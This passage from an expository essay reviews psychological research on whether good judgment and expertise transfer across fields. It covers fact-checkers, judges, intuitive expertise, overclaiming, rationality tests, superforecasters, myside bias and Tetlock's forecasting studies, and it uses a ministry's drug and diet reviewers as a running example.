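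Two of the historians worked much like the fact-checkers, so there were large differences between individuals that the averages don't show. Wineburg and McGrew acknowledge that their samples were small and that other websites might have given different results. They also didn't test the fact-checkers outside their own field, where they might have done just as badly with seventeenth-century letters as the historians did online. The scores mostly reflect whether people discovered who was behind a website, which is useful but not conclusive evidence of whether its claims are true.

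### Judges and questions outside the law

Weighing evidence well also means ignoring what is irrelevant, including one's own politics, and judges are supposed to be good at this. In *“Ideology” or “Situation Sense”?*, Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) tested 253 American state judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public on two ambiguous laws.

In one case, people had left hundreds of refillable water containers in a desert wildlife reserve on the Mexican border, where the law forbade depositing "junk" or "debris". Half of the participants read that the defendants were aid workers who had left the water for migrants crossing illegally, and the other half that they were construction workers building a fence to keep migrants out. In the second case, a police officer had leaked confidential information without knowing that a law forbade it. Participants read that the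 recipient was either a centre that provided abortion services or one that counselled women against abortion.

Members of the public interpreted the laws in ways that suited their values, although none of these details affects what the laws mean. Kahan and colleagues measured those values with questions about equality and individual freedom. Law students showed the same tendency to a slightly smaller degree, but judges and lawyers did not. The study included enough judges to have a better than 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect half the size of the public's.

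Kahan and colleagues also asked everyone to rate the seriousness of risks such as global warming and legal marijuana. On these questions, the judges divided along the same cultural lines as the public. The researchers conclude that legal training and experience protect people from this bias only when they are reasoning about law.

Kahan and colleagues doubt that general intelligence could explain the judges' neutrality. In an earlier study, judges averaged 1.23 on a short test of resisting tempting wrong answers, compared with about 0.65 for the public. But other research has found that people who are good at this kind of thinking are more divided along cultural lines on issues such as climate change, perhaps because they are better at defending what their group believes. Kahan's team thinks that lawyers instead learn to recognize types of case and the features that matter in each, a skill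 that would not help them with questions about the climate.

A simpler explanation for part of the result is that the legal problems gave people a text to interpret and a set of facts, while the risk questions only asked for a rating. A judge might give a politically predictable rating of the risk from global warming and still read a new climate study fairly. Researchers could test this by giving judges versions of the same study with opposite results and seeing whether their opinion of its methods changed. Because both laws in the legal half of the experiment were ambiguous, that half shows that judges' values did not sway them, but not that they reached the correct answer.

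### General method and local knowledge

These experiments suggest that skill at weighing evidence has two parts. One is general method, such as asking for a control group, checking how common something is to begin with, and looking for rival explanations. The other is knowledge of the field, including which sources are misleading, which effects are plausible, and which measurements are unreliable. The ministry's drug reviewer would need both parts to judge diet studies.

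| General method | Local knowledge about diet research |
|---|---|
| Ask whether the groups were alike to begin with | People who eat a lot of vegetables may also smoke less |
| Ask how the researchers measured things | People misremember what they ate |
| Ask how often claims like this turn out true | The record of earlier diet claims in large trials |
| Ask who gains from the result | Which research institutes are fronts for food companies |

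The reviewer could carry over everything in the left-hand column from drug research and still reach a bad verdict because one item in the right-hand column was missing. The outsiders' Coca-Cola studies were logical but unworkable for the same reason.

The same evidence can even have opposite meanings in different fields. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, describe nurses in intensive care units for newborns who could detect dangerous infections before blood tests did. Researchers worked out which signs the nurses were using and found that a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A nurse who had worked only with adults might mistake a sick baby for a healthy one, and general reasoning methods would not reveal the mistake.

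The evidence that general methods carry over to other fields is weaker than it may look. The best support is Schunn and Anderson's experiment, which stayed within psychology. None of the experiments tested whether experts remember base rates (how common something is in general) when they leave their field. Experts often neglect general rules even in their own field. Kahneman and Klein recall a study from about 1970 in which trained methodologists and statisticians, including two who had written statistics textbooks, judged by intuition how many people an experiment needed. They got it wrong, although they certainly knew the rules.

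Many psychologists have explained expertise almost entirely by knowledge of the field. The National Academies' *How People Learn* (2000) attributes the difference between experts and novices to extensive knowledge, which affects what experts notice and how they interpret it, and not simply to general abilities or strategies. Schunn and Anderson suggest that this view reflects the tasks researchers chose. Much of the research was on chess, or on simple physics problems that experts had seen many times, so recognizing a familiar pattern was enough. Scientists work on unanswered questions, so they must rely less on recognition and more on general rules. If this is right, general methods should be most useful for judging unusual claims, where specialists have less experience to draw on.

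### When experience produces skill

Insiders in some fields are not good at their jobs, contrary to what has been assumed so far. A reviewer from outside those fields would be at little disadvantage compared with them.

Kahneman studied how intuition goes wrong, while Klein studied firefighters and others whose intuition is often right. They set out to write about their disagreements and found that they mostly agreed. They argue that people develop reliable intuition only when their environment is regular enough to offer valid cues and they get enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues. There are usually signs before a burning building collapses, and a fire commander soon finds out whether a guess was right. Share prices already reflect what the public knows, so a trader can work for decades without finding a dependable cue.

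Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that researchers disagreed about experts because they studied different kinds. Researchers who studied decisions looked mainly at fields such as clinical psychology, where people judge human behaviour, while those who studied thinking looked at fields such as physics, where the problems are stable. According to Kahneman and Klein, Shanteau's review found real expertise among astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, accountants, grain inspectors and livestock judges, but poor performance among stockbrokers, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, intelligence analysts and court judges. Long-term political forecasting probably belongs with the second group, because the experts studied by the psychologist Philip Tetlock did no better at it than newspaper readers.

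Nurses, physicians and auditors show expertise in some of their professional tasks but not in others. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule. An auditor may be good with unpaid bills but poor at spotting signs of fraud, and weather forecasters are better at predicting rain than hail. Experts can therefore step outside their competence without changing jobs. A financial analyst may be skilled at judging whether a company will do well, but not at judging whether its shares are underpriced.

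The finding about court judges need not conflict with the experiment on ambiguous laws, where they did well, because staying neutral about what a statute means is a different task from, say, predicting whether a defendant will offend again. *Expertise of Court Judges*, a 2010 chapter that Dalgleish co-wrote, argues that it makes more sense to assess experts on the specific tasks of their job than on general characteristics.

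Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed to have a gift for predicting which patients on a ward would develop typhoid. His predictions came true because he was spreading the disease himself, by feeling patients' tongues to check his hunches without washing his hands in between.

When the available cues predict an outcome only weakly, a simple formula often does better than an expert. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, most of them in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared experts' judgments with mechanical ones. The mechanical method was more accurate in 63 studies and the experts in 8, while the other 65 showed no real difference. Formulas do better partly because they always give the same answer for the same case, while people who see a case twice often reach different conclusions.

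The ministry should therefore look at how diet experts learned their trade before assuming that they know better than the drug reviewer. Later, larger trials can correct a drug reviewer's judgments. If large trials of diets are rarer, a nutrition researcher with thirty years' experience may have had few such corrections. That researcher would still know a lot that the drug reviewer doesn't, such as how people misreport their meals, but the long career would be weak evidence that they can tell which diet claims are true.

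### Confidence without the skill

An expert who moves to a new field usually still acts with an expert's confidence. Years of feedback may have justified that confidence in the old field, but the expert may have no such basis for it in the new one.

Kahneman and Klein say that nothing in the experience of an intuition marks it as sound or unsound. As a young soldier in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would succeed. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate.

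Confidence often depends more on whether the evidence fits together than on how good it is. This is a particular danger in diet research. If ten studies all ignore smoking, they may agree because they share that flaw, and a reviewer who notices only the agreement will be too confident.

Klein has found that weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists typically refuse to judge matters outside their competence. Kahneman and Klein connect this with the standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for mistakes in their fields. If so, the conditions that produce skill also help people learn its limits, and experts from fields without those conditions are more likely to overreach.

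In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015) studied overclaiming, a form of overreach in which people claim to know things that don't exist. They asked people how well they knew various terms, some of them invented. People who thought they knew a lot about finance were more likely to claim knowledge of invented financial concepts, regardless of how much they actually knew. Warning people that some of the terms were invented did not remove the pattern, so they probably weren't just trying to impress anyone. In another experiment, people who had taken an easy geography quiz claimed to know more nonexistent places than people who had taken a hard one. Since the researchers assigned the quizzes, this suggests that feeling like an expert causes some of the overclaiming.

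These results are about people who *believe* they are experts, so they don't show that real experts overclaim the most. Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2024), in *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?*, separated real expertise from self-perceived expertise. People with real expertise overclaimed less, and people who merely considered themselves experts overclaimed more. Real expertise reduced overclaiming most among people who also thought highly of their own knowledge.

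The person most at risk is therefore someone who knows little about a subject but thinks they know a lot. An expert who has moved to a neighbouring field could easily be in that position. In the 2015 experiments, though, overclaiming depended on how much people thought they knew about each particular subject. Someone who felt expert in biology overclaimed in biology, but not necessarily in anything else. This is another reason to worry more about a drug reviewer who sees nutrition as just more medicine than about one who sees it as an unfamiliar field.

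The ministry could easily check this by adding a few invented terms to a questionnaire about nutrition research. A reviewer who claimed to know them would be a poor choice to work unsupervised. But recognizing none of them might only show modesty, so the ministry would still need to test the reviewer's verdicts on diet claims that are already settled.

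## Is there a general skill of good judgment?

No ministry can test every reviewer on every subject, so it would be useful if some people were good at weighing evidence of any kind. To look for such a general skill, psychologists give the same people several different tests and check whether those who do well on one also do well on the others. They usually do, at least slightly, but it is less clear what this shows.

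### How a general factor is extracted

In 1904 Charles Spearman reported that people's scores on different mental tests tend to correlate, and he proposed that a single general factor explained the correlations. A test's correlation with this factor is called its loading. If the factor is all the tests have in common, the correlation between any two tests equals the product of their loadings.

Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, provide a real example. They tested 331 adults aged 18 to 35, recruited in Atlanta. Three of the tests were about rational thinking:

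- Base rates: a group contains 996 women and 4 men, and the description of someone picked at random sounds like a man. Is the person more likely to be a man or a woman? (A woman.)
- Conjunctions: Linda sounds like a feminist activist. Is she more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement? (A bank teller, since that includes all the feminist ones.)
- Cards: which cards must you turn over to check a rule such as "if a card has an A on one side, it has an even number on the other"? (The A and any odd number.)

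| | Base rates | Conjunctions | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rates | 1 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Conjunctions | 0.49 | 1 | 0.29 |
| Cards | 0.19 | 0.29 | 1 |

If the three loadings are a, b and c, then ab = 0.49, ac = 0.19 and bc = 0.29. Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third gives a² = 0.49 × 0.19 / 0.29 = 0.32, so a is 0.57. The same method gives 0.86 for b and 0.34 for c. Squaring a loading gives the share of that test's variance the factor explains, which is 32 per cent for base rates, 75 per cent for conjunctions and 11 per cent for cards. The "general" factor therefore mostly reflects the conjunction test.

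The calculation can't show that a single factor is the right explanation, because three loadings can reproduce almost any three positive correlations. Four tests give six correlations but only four loadings, so a single factor might not fit. Burgoyne and colleagues gave a fourth test, which asked for the probability of a disease after a positive result. People who did better on the other three tests gave answers further from the correct one. The researchers acknowledge that this could be evidence against a single underlying ability, but they left the test out of the factor because including it would have made the factor hard to interpret.

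Even a factor that fits well need not correspond to any one ability. Suppose nine small, unrelated skills are equally important. Test A draws on skills 1 to 6, Test B on skills 4 to 9, and Test C on skills 1 to 3 and 7 to 9. Each pair of tests shares three of its six skills, so every correlation is 0.5 and every test has a loading of 0.71 on the shared factor. Yet no skill contributes to all three tests. The same caution applies to any table of scores, including AI models' benchmark scores.

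### Why a general factor doesn't promise transfer

Different skills can share a part that training doesn't change, which could explain why they correlate even though chess, music and memory training produced almost no far transfer.

Suppose a reviewer's skill at judging drug claims is the sum of a general skill and knowledge of drug research, and skill at judging diet claims is the sum of the same general skill and knowledge of diet research. If these three parts vary equally and independently across reviewers, skill at drug claims and skill at diet claims correlate at 0.5. A course that raised everyone's knowledge of drug research by the same amount would not change their skill at diet claims or the correlation. To improve their skill at diet claims, the course would have to improve the general skill, which may depend on genes, years of schooling or lifelong habits.

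So a general factor would help the ministry somewhat in choosing reviewers, and less in training them. With a correlation of 0.5, reviewers at the 84th percentile for drug claims would, on average, be at about the 69th percentile for diet claims.

### Is rationality more than intelligence?

If there is a general skill of judgment, it might just be intelligence. The psychologist Keith Stanovich thinks it is partly something else. His argument in Scientific American's *Rational and Irrational Thought* goes roughly like this:

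1. Rational people need the inclination to think hard when an easy answer is available, and not only the ability to do so.
2. They also need to know certain rules, such as those of probability and scientific inference.
3. Intelligence tests don't directly measure this inclination or this knowledge.
4. They don't measure them indirectly either, because people with high IQs do only slightly better on tests of rational thinking.
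5. Intelligence tests therefore miss much of what makes people rational.

To illustrate the inclination, Stanovich uses a puzzle by the computer scientist Hector Levesque. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at George, and if she isn't, Jack is looking at her. More than 80 per cent of people say they can't tell, but most can work it out when told to consider both possibilities. Stanovich and Toplak (2023), in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, add that intelligence tests don't contain tempting wrong answers of this kind, and that the test instructions are meant to remove any doubt about what the task is.

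Stanovich illustrates missing knowledge with the results of a medical treatment. Among treated patients, 200 improved and 75 did not. Among untreated patients, 50 improved and 15 did not. Most people conclude that the treatment worked, although 73 per cent of treated patients improved, compared with 77 per cent of untreated patients.

The premise about correlations is the most disputed. Stanovich puts the correlation with IQ at 0.20 to 0.30 for avoiding lazy thinking and 0.25 to 0.35 for knowing the rules. An article in the British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* argues that correlations of about this size leave room for large discrepancies even after correction for unreliable tests and restricted range. But longer tests have produced much higher figures, including Stanovich's own battery, the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking, and the Adult Decision-Making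 Competence scale, which Bruine de Bruin and colleagues published in 2007. Burgoyne and colleagues collect these results:

| Measure of rationality | Measure of ability | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Stanovich and West's 1998 composite | SAT, a college entrance test | 0.53 |
| Stanovich's battery, probability and statistics parts | Cognitive ability | About 0.50 |
| Stanovich's battery, all 20 parts | Short verbal test | 0.70 |
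| Decision-making competence | Raven's Matrices, a test of visual patterns | 0.61 |
| Decision-making competence | Reading comprehension | 0.50 |

Noise probably explains some of the gap, because single tasks are often unreliable. In the Atlanta data, the base-rate test correlated at 0.33 with Raven's Matrices, but its reliability was only 0.46. Spearman's correction for unreliability raises that correlation to 0.54. It raises the conjunction test's correlation from 0.39 to 0.52, but the card test's only from 0.19 to 0.26. The card test was so hard that people averaged less than 10% correct, which may have hidden real differences between them.

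Some researchers argue that rationality and intelligence are practically the same. The 2019 paper *General mental ability and decision-making competence* calls the two "theoretically distinct but empirically redundant". Dolan (2025), in *Twin study suggests rationality and intelligence share the same genetic roots*, reports on research suggesting that a test of irrationality may simply be another test of low intelligence.

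Burgoyne and colleagues' results suggest that rationality and general intelligence overlap but are not the same. They used latent variables, which estimate what several tests share and leave out the noise specific to each. The correlation between rationality and general intelligence was 0.54, so the two shared about 29 per cent of their variance. A model that treated them as identical fitted the data significantly worse. The three rationality tests still had something in common after the researchers removed the influence of general intelligence. This common factor might be a real skill, but the researchers note that it could partly reflect similar question formats.

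Stanovich and Toplak think that much of the difference lies in actively open-minded thinking, a willingness to consider evidence against one's own opinions and to put off deciding. Scores on their questionnaire about it correlated with all 20 parts of Stanovich's battery, and improved on predictions from cognitive ability for 17 of them. The improvement may be small, though. In a 2008 study that Burgoyne and colleagues cite, a measure of thinking styles explained only another 3 per cent of the variance in rationality after accounting for SAT scores. Bruine de Bruin and colleagues give better evidence that rationality tests measure something beyond cognitive ability. They found that lower decision-making competence predicted more bad outcomes in people's lives, even after they controlled for fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

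Stanovich therefore seems right that intelligence and rationality differ, but his correlations of 0.20 to 0.35 understate how closely they are related. It is also uncertain whether rationality is a single skill. *The heuristics-and-biases inventory* (Berthet and de Gardelle, 2023) reviewed 108 studies of 41 biases and left open for future research whether one factor or several underlie them.

### Gold and silver standards

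Most of these tests compare people's answers with the rules of logic and probability, but the ministry is more interested in whether its reviewers are right about the world. In *How generalizable is good judgment?*, Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) tested whether people who are unusually accurate about the world also do well by other standards. They call truth and logic the gold standards of judgment. When neither is available, researchers can use two silver standards.

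| Standard | What it requires | A reviewer who fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Correspondence (gold) | Judgments match the truth | Gives 80 per cent to claims that are mostly false |
| Coherence (gold) | Judgments obey logic and probability | Thinks a drug likelier to cure two diseases than one of them |
| Consistency (silver) | Similar cases get similar judgments | Rates the same trial differently on Monday and Friday |
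| Discrimination (silver) | Different cases get different judgments | Gives every trial the same rating |

In one study that Mellers and colleagues describe, 27 family doctors estimated the probability of heart failure in 45 patients, five of whom appeared twice. In 13 per cent of the repeated cases, a doctor's two estimates differed by more than 20 percentage points. We can see that this is a problem without knowing which patients had heart failure. But meeting the silver standards proves little by itself. A reviewer who gives 90 per cent to every claim from a famous university and 10 per cent to all others is consistent and discriminates sharply, but may still be wrong most of the time.

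Mellers and colleagues compared undergraduates with two groups of forecasters from a series of tournaments on world politics. Superforecasters had finished in the top 2 per cent, while regular forecasters had been less accurate. The researchers ran two surveys six months apart, and 52 superforecasters and 35 regular forecasters took part in both.

For the silver standards, participants read predictions such as "it is likely that" China will seize a disputed shoal, then gave the probability they thought the phrase conveyed and the lowest and highest it could plausibly mean. The researchers treated people as more consistent if their ranges were narrow and if they gave a phrase the same meaning whatever the event. They measured discrimination by how far apart people placed phrases such as "almost impossible" and "almost certain".

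The coherence tasks included choosing between medical tests and solving probability problems. In one problem, 1 per cent of women screened have breast cancer. The test detects 80 per cent of cancers but gives a positive result for 9.6 per cent of healthy women. Of 1,000 women, about 8 with cancer and 95 without it will test positive, so a woman with a positive result has about an 8 per cent chance of having cancer.

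| | Superforecasters | Regular forecasters | Undergraduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in first survey | 173 | 75 | 92 |
| People in second survey | 67 | 90 | 186 |
| Width of range for "almost certain" (second survey) | 20 points | 32 points | 39 points |
| Average gap between neighbouring phrases (second survey) | 18 points | 13 points | 9 points |
| Chose the more informative medical test | 77% | 63% | 54% |
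| Declined a useless medical test | 71% | 63% | 38% |
| Solved the breast cancer problem | 40% | 18% | 11% |
| Solved a similar problem about HIV | 78% | 49% | 44% |

Superforecasters came first or tied for first on every task. They gave narrower ranges in 15 of 20 comparisons with the other groups, although the event influenced their reading of a phrase as much as anyone else's. They also did best on all five probability problems. But when they got a problem wrong, they were usually about as far off as other people who got it wrong, so their advantage seems to come from knowing or remembering to use the right rule rather than from better intuition about probability.

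When Mellers and colleagues combined each person's scores, the total correlated with being a superforecaster at 0.46 in the first survey and 0.60 in the second. Correcting for unreliability raised these correlations to 0.73 and 0.84 (the paper's discussion gives the second as 0.82). The researchers conclude that good judgment may be more unified than psychologists had thought.

But the groups differed in more than accuracy. The forecasters were 37 years old on average and all had degrees, while the undergraduates were about 20 and had none. Regular forecasters are a fairer comparison, but they had worked alone and without training in probability, whereas superforecasters had worked in elite teams. Superforecasters also scored higher on intelligence than the average forecaster.

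The corrected correlations are doubtful too. They imply that the combined scores had reliabilities of only about 0.40 and 0.51. The measure of reliability depends on how well the different tests agree, so the correction treats any disagreement between them as noise, though some of it may arise because the tests measure separate skills.

The separate skills were only weakly related, with correlations averaging 0.20. The highest, 0.39, was between consistency and discrimination in the second survey, which were both scored from the same task. A factor extracted from that survey's three correlations has loadings of 0.81 for discrimination and 0.48 for consistency, but only 0.31 for coherence. Such a factor would mostly reflect how people turn phrases about uncertainty into numbers, and the forecasters had spent months putting numbers on uncertain events.

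Mellers and colleagues also cite several earlier studies that found only weak links between coherence and accuracy, including two that Wright and Ayton published in 1987. They suggest that the people in these studies differed too little in skill, which is plausible because a narrow range of skill weakens correlations. But comparing the top 2 per cent of forecasters with students strengthens the correlation, because it leaves out many of the people in between. The correlation among ordinary people is probably somewhere between the two sets of results.

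Even a weak link between coherence and accuracy can be useful when many people's forecasts are combined. In some experiments, researchers gave more weight to the forecasts of people who had done well on coherence tasks. The combined forecasts were more than 30 per cent more accurate than a simple average. The ministry could try weighting the judgments of a panel of reviewers in the same way, though it would be unwise to choose a single reviewer by this method.

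### Bias towards one's own side

A good reasoner may still judge evidence too favourably when it supports a theory they like, which psychologists call myside bias. In politics, it affects both sides about equally. *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto and colleagues, 2018) combined 51 experiments with over 18,000 participants. Most of the experiments compared how people judged the same information when it helped their side and when it hurt it. The average effect was a correlation of 0.24 for liberals and 0.26 for conservatives, and the difference was not statistically significant.

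Own-side bias doesn't seem to be a stable trait, so the ministry probably couldn't screen for it once, using any topic. *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence*, a review of the research, finds that the size of the bias has very little to do with intelligence. Stanovich and Toplak report that their open-mindedness questionnaire predicts most biases but not this one, which is a problem for the questionnaire because avoiding own-side bias is close to the definition of open-mindedness. They also report that people who are very biased on one issue tend not to be especially biased on another, while some beliefs reliably produce more bias than others. They suggest that the bias may depend more on the belief than on the person.

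Their explanation is that own-side bias protects convictions, which people hold with strong feeling and often on moral grounds. For example, most people would object to hearing that left-handers on another planet are morally inferior, but hardly anyone would mind hearing that roses there are always brown. The American judges set their values aside when they read statutes but not when they rated the risks of global warming, which also suggests that the same person can be neutral about one kind of question and partisan about another.

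In the main study of *Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence* (Stolp, Finn and colleagues, 2026), 1,359 Germans judged 20 factual claims about climate and energy or about migration and crime. The correct answer suited the left for half of the claims and the right for the other half. Someone who did better on the claims that suited the right had a right-leaning bias, and the size of the gap measured its strength. Between the two topics, the direction of people's bias correlated at 0.35 and its strength at only 0.10.

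The figure for direction partly reflects people's consistent politics, especially because the researchers kept only claims on which political orientation predicted people's answers. The figure for strength is more relevant to whether some people are generally more biased, but it may be too low. Each topic had only ten claims, and if the answers that suited one side were easier, an unbiased person would appear biased.

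Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, looked for traits that predict own-side bias in two studies, one about American politics and the other about COVID-19 vaccines. None of the 15 traits they measured reliably predicted it in both. But in both studies, people who were better at telling true claims from false ones tended to score higher on a general factor that combined reflective thinking, open-mindedness, and resistance to conspiracy theories and profound-sounding nonsense. The two studies had different participants, so they don't show whether people biased on one topic would also be biased on the other. They do suggest that skill at telling true from false is more general than fairness to the other side.

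Not all the evidence supports this. Dolan (2022), in *Greater intellectual humility is associated with reduced political myside bias*, describes research in which people who were more willing to admit they might be wrong showed less bias. But in three studies, Han, Jayawickreme and Fleeson (2025), in *Myside Bias Can be a Sign of Good Thinking*, found that intellectually humble and open-minded people showed *more* own-side bias, though they were also more accurate about arguments for their own side. Because these results conflict, a personality questionnaire would be a poor way to screen reviewers.

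The ministry should instead find out what a reviewer already believes about the topic. A reviewer with no stake in any drug may still be a committed vegan. The ministry could test the reviewer on settled claims about diet, half with answers that would please a vegan and half with answers that would please a cattle farmer. If other people found the two halves equally hard, a reviewer who did much better on one half would probably be favouring a side.

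## Does forecasting accuracy hold across subjects?

Forecasting is the best test of whether people's judgment holds up across subjects, because researchers can check forecasts against what happened instead of grading the reasoning behind them. If someone gives a 70 per cent chance of a coup this year, everyone will know by New Year's Day whether it happened. The same people can also answer hundreds of questions about elections, oil prices and epidemics, and researchers can score every answer with the same measure, the Brier score.

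Raw Brier scores can't be compared between easy and hard subjects. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) describes a common correction. Researchers take a person's score on a question, subtract the average score of everyone who answered it, and divide by the standard deviation of those scores. Suppose a forecaster scores 0.30 on a hard question where the average is 0.40 and the standard deviation is 0.10. The corrected score is −1, and lower is better. A score of 0.05 on an easy question with an average of 0.08 and a standard deviation of 0.03 also comes to −1.

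Forecasting studies measure several things that are easy to confuse. Skill is stable if this year's best election forecasters are also next year's best, but those forecasters may still be bad at predicting oil prices. Cross-domain correlation measures whether people who are good at predicting elections also tend to be good at predicting oil prices. Comparisons of specialists with outsiders measure how much it helps to know the subject. There is plenty of evidence about stability and about specialists, but much less about cross-domain correlation, which is what the ministry would need to know about if it wanted to choose diet reviewers by their record on drugs.

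### Experts inside and outside their own subject

Philip Tetlock spent almost twenty years studying people who analysed politics and economics for a living, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). According to *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), 284 experts made about 29,000 predictions on matters such as the stability of multi-ethnic states and the risk of war.

Collins describes Tetlock's test of expert forecasts in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. Experts divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75 per cent, between 1.75 and 3.25 per cent, or above 3.25 per cent, according to how likely they thought each one was. Tetlock then scored their calibration and discrimination.

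The experts averaged 12 years' experience, and most had doctorates. Yet their forecasts were barely better than giving each outcome a one-in-three chance, and worse than simply predicting that recent trends would continue. More elaborate statistical models did better still. *Book review expert political judgment* (2019) quotes Tetlock's estimate that these models explained 47 per cent of the variation in outcomes on average, while the best human forecasters struggled to explain more than 20 per cent.

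The experts also did about as well outside their own subject as inside it. Menand reports in *Everybody’s an Expert* that knowing a little about a region could improve people's forecasts, but knowing a lot could make them worse. He quotes Tetlock as saying that "we reach the point of diminishing marginal predictive returns for knowledge disconcertingly quickly".

Outsiders could match specialists because good judgment is general, which would be good news for the ministry, or because the events are too unpredictable for anyone to forecast with skill, which would be bad news. Tetlock's results suggest a bit of both. Berkeley undergraduates did far worse than the experts, so the experts did share some useful ability or knowledge. But a simple rule about trends beat the experts, so that ability or knowledge must have been limited.

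The questions may also have hidden some of the experts' skill. Collins repeats the economist Bryan Caplan's objection that the three options ruled out absurd answers in advance, such as an economy growing by a million per cent. Specialists might have stood out more on questions that left room for ignorant mistakes. They also had nothing at stake in the survey, and probably answered many of the questions off the top of their heads.

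Accuracy depended more on how the experts thought than on what they had studied. Tetlock called some of them hedgehogs, who know one big thing and apply it everywhere, and others foxes, who piece together many small and sometimes conflicting ideas. Foxes had better calibration and discrimination. After an unexpected result, they changed their opinions by about 59 per cent of the amount that probability theory required, compared with 19 per cent for hedgehogs.

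But foxes did badly at a different task. Some experts estimated the chance that Canada would break up, and then the chances of many detailed scenarios that covered the same possibilities. Probabilities for a complete set of scenarios should add up to 1, but the experts' added up to 1.58 on average, and the foxes' to 2.09. Even after the foxes adjusted their numbers to add up to 1, their forecasts were less accurate than before, and no better than the hedgehogs'. Their habit of seeing many sides of a question seems to have hurt them when they had to imagine ways that something could happen.

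### Nuclear weapons and borders

Tetlock had also asked a few people to forecast 25 years ahead, and the last of those forecasts came due in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues report the results in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. They complain that reviewers of the original study often exaggerated how badly experts had done, and they looked for subjects on which knowledge might help.

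Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated how likely 21 countries, such as Pakistan, Iran and Sweden, were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions would secede. Four people in 1988 and 11 in 1997 counted as specialists in nuclear proliferation, and nine in 1997 counted as specialists in border disputes. The 1997 specialists had to have written articles or similar work on their topic.

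The table combines all three time periods. The skill scores adjust for the overall rate of change and use the uncertainty terms from Tetlock and colleagues.

| | Specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear weapons** | | |
| Brier score | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Skill score | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| Forecasts above 50 per cent that proved wrong | 23% | 45% |
| **Borders** | | |
| Brier score | 0.097 | 0.092 |
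| Skill score | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Forecasts above 50 per cent that proved wrong | 24% | 27% |

Specialists in proliferation were clearly better than other forecasters at predicting it. Specialists in border disputes did slightly worse than others at predicting those disputes, but the difference could easily be chance. Whether expertise helps therefore depends on the subject, even within world politics and even when the questions have the same form.

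The proliferation specialists' advantage came almost entirely from distinguishing better between countries. Their resolution was 0.046, twice the others' 0.023, while miscalibration was small in both groups, at 0.002 and 0.003. This is consistent with the idea that outsiders can bring good calibration but need local knowledge to tell one country from another. It isn't strong evidence, because the events were rare and 65 per cent of all the estimates were zero, so almost anyone who expected little change would have looked well calibrated.

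Tetlock and colleagues had expected expertise to improve forecasts more when experts get the feedback they need to turn knowledge into accurate judgments. Kahneman and Klein's view of intuition suggests that a lack of feedback might explain the result on borders, but the study didn't measure how much feedback either kind of specialist had received. Borders were harder for everyone to forecast, and as forecasts reached further ahead, errors about borders grew two and a half times as fast.

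The study is small, and Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge its weaknesses. Participants spent only about a minute on each country and could only choose probabilities in steps of 10 points. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers, so the result depends heavily on how a few specialists rated three countries. The statistical test also overstates the strength of the evidence, because it treats the 5-, 10- and 25-year forecasts for each country as independent even though they overlap. For example, someone who was right about Pakistan's nuclear tests over five years was bound to be right about the same tests over ten.

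The participants in 1997 also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. On average, proliferation specialists put it at 11 per cent within 25 years and the others at 18 per cent. No such attack happened, so the specialists scored better. If one had happened between 2007 and 2022, the specialists would have scored worse, with a Brier score of 0.40 against the others' 0.37. Because a single event can reverse a ranking, measuring skill takes many questions.

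### Do good forecasters stay good?

In 2011, IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, started a tournament in which university teams competed to forecast world events. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, did so well that after two years the agency stopped funding the other four teams. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 of the project's forecasters made on 344 questions over three years.

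According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, about 70 per cent of each year's superforecasters kept that status the following year. If success had been pure luck, only about 2 per cent would have.

This figure probably overstates how stable individual skill is. If superforecasters had to finish in the top 2 per cent again to keep their status, and scores followed a bell curve, 70 per cent would keep it only if people's scores in consecutive years correlated at about 0.95. Few psychological tests are that reliable. The project also put superforecasters into teams together, where they could share information and arguments, and Moore and colleagues found that working in teams improved accuracy. Some superforecasters may therefore have stayed at the top because their teammates helped them.

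The project also tested training, in what AI Impacts describes as a randomized trial. Some forecasters took a lesson of about an hour on asking how often similar events had happened before, averaging several opinions, using statistical models where possible, and watching out for common biases. Moore and colleagues report that the lesson halved overconfidence over the following year. Forecasters as a whole were overconfident by only about 3 percentage points, and those with both training and teammates by about 1. The lesson covered forecasting in general, not any particular country, so this is a rare case in which a short course in rules helped for months on questions it hadn't covered. The rules of evidence in the New Jersey experiment also worked on new topics, but the researchers tested people immediately and hinted that the rules might help.

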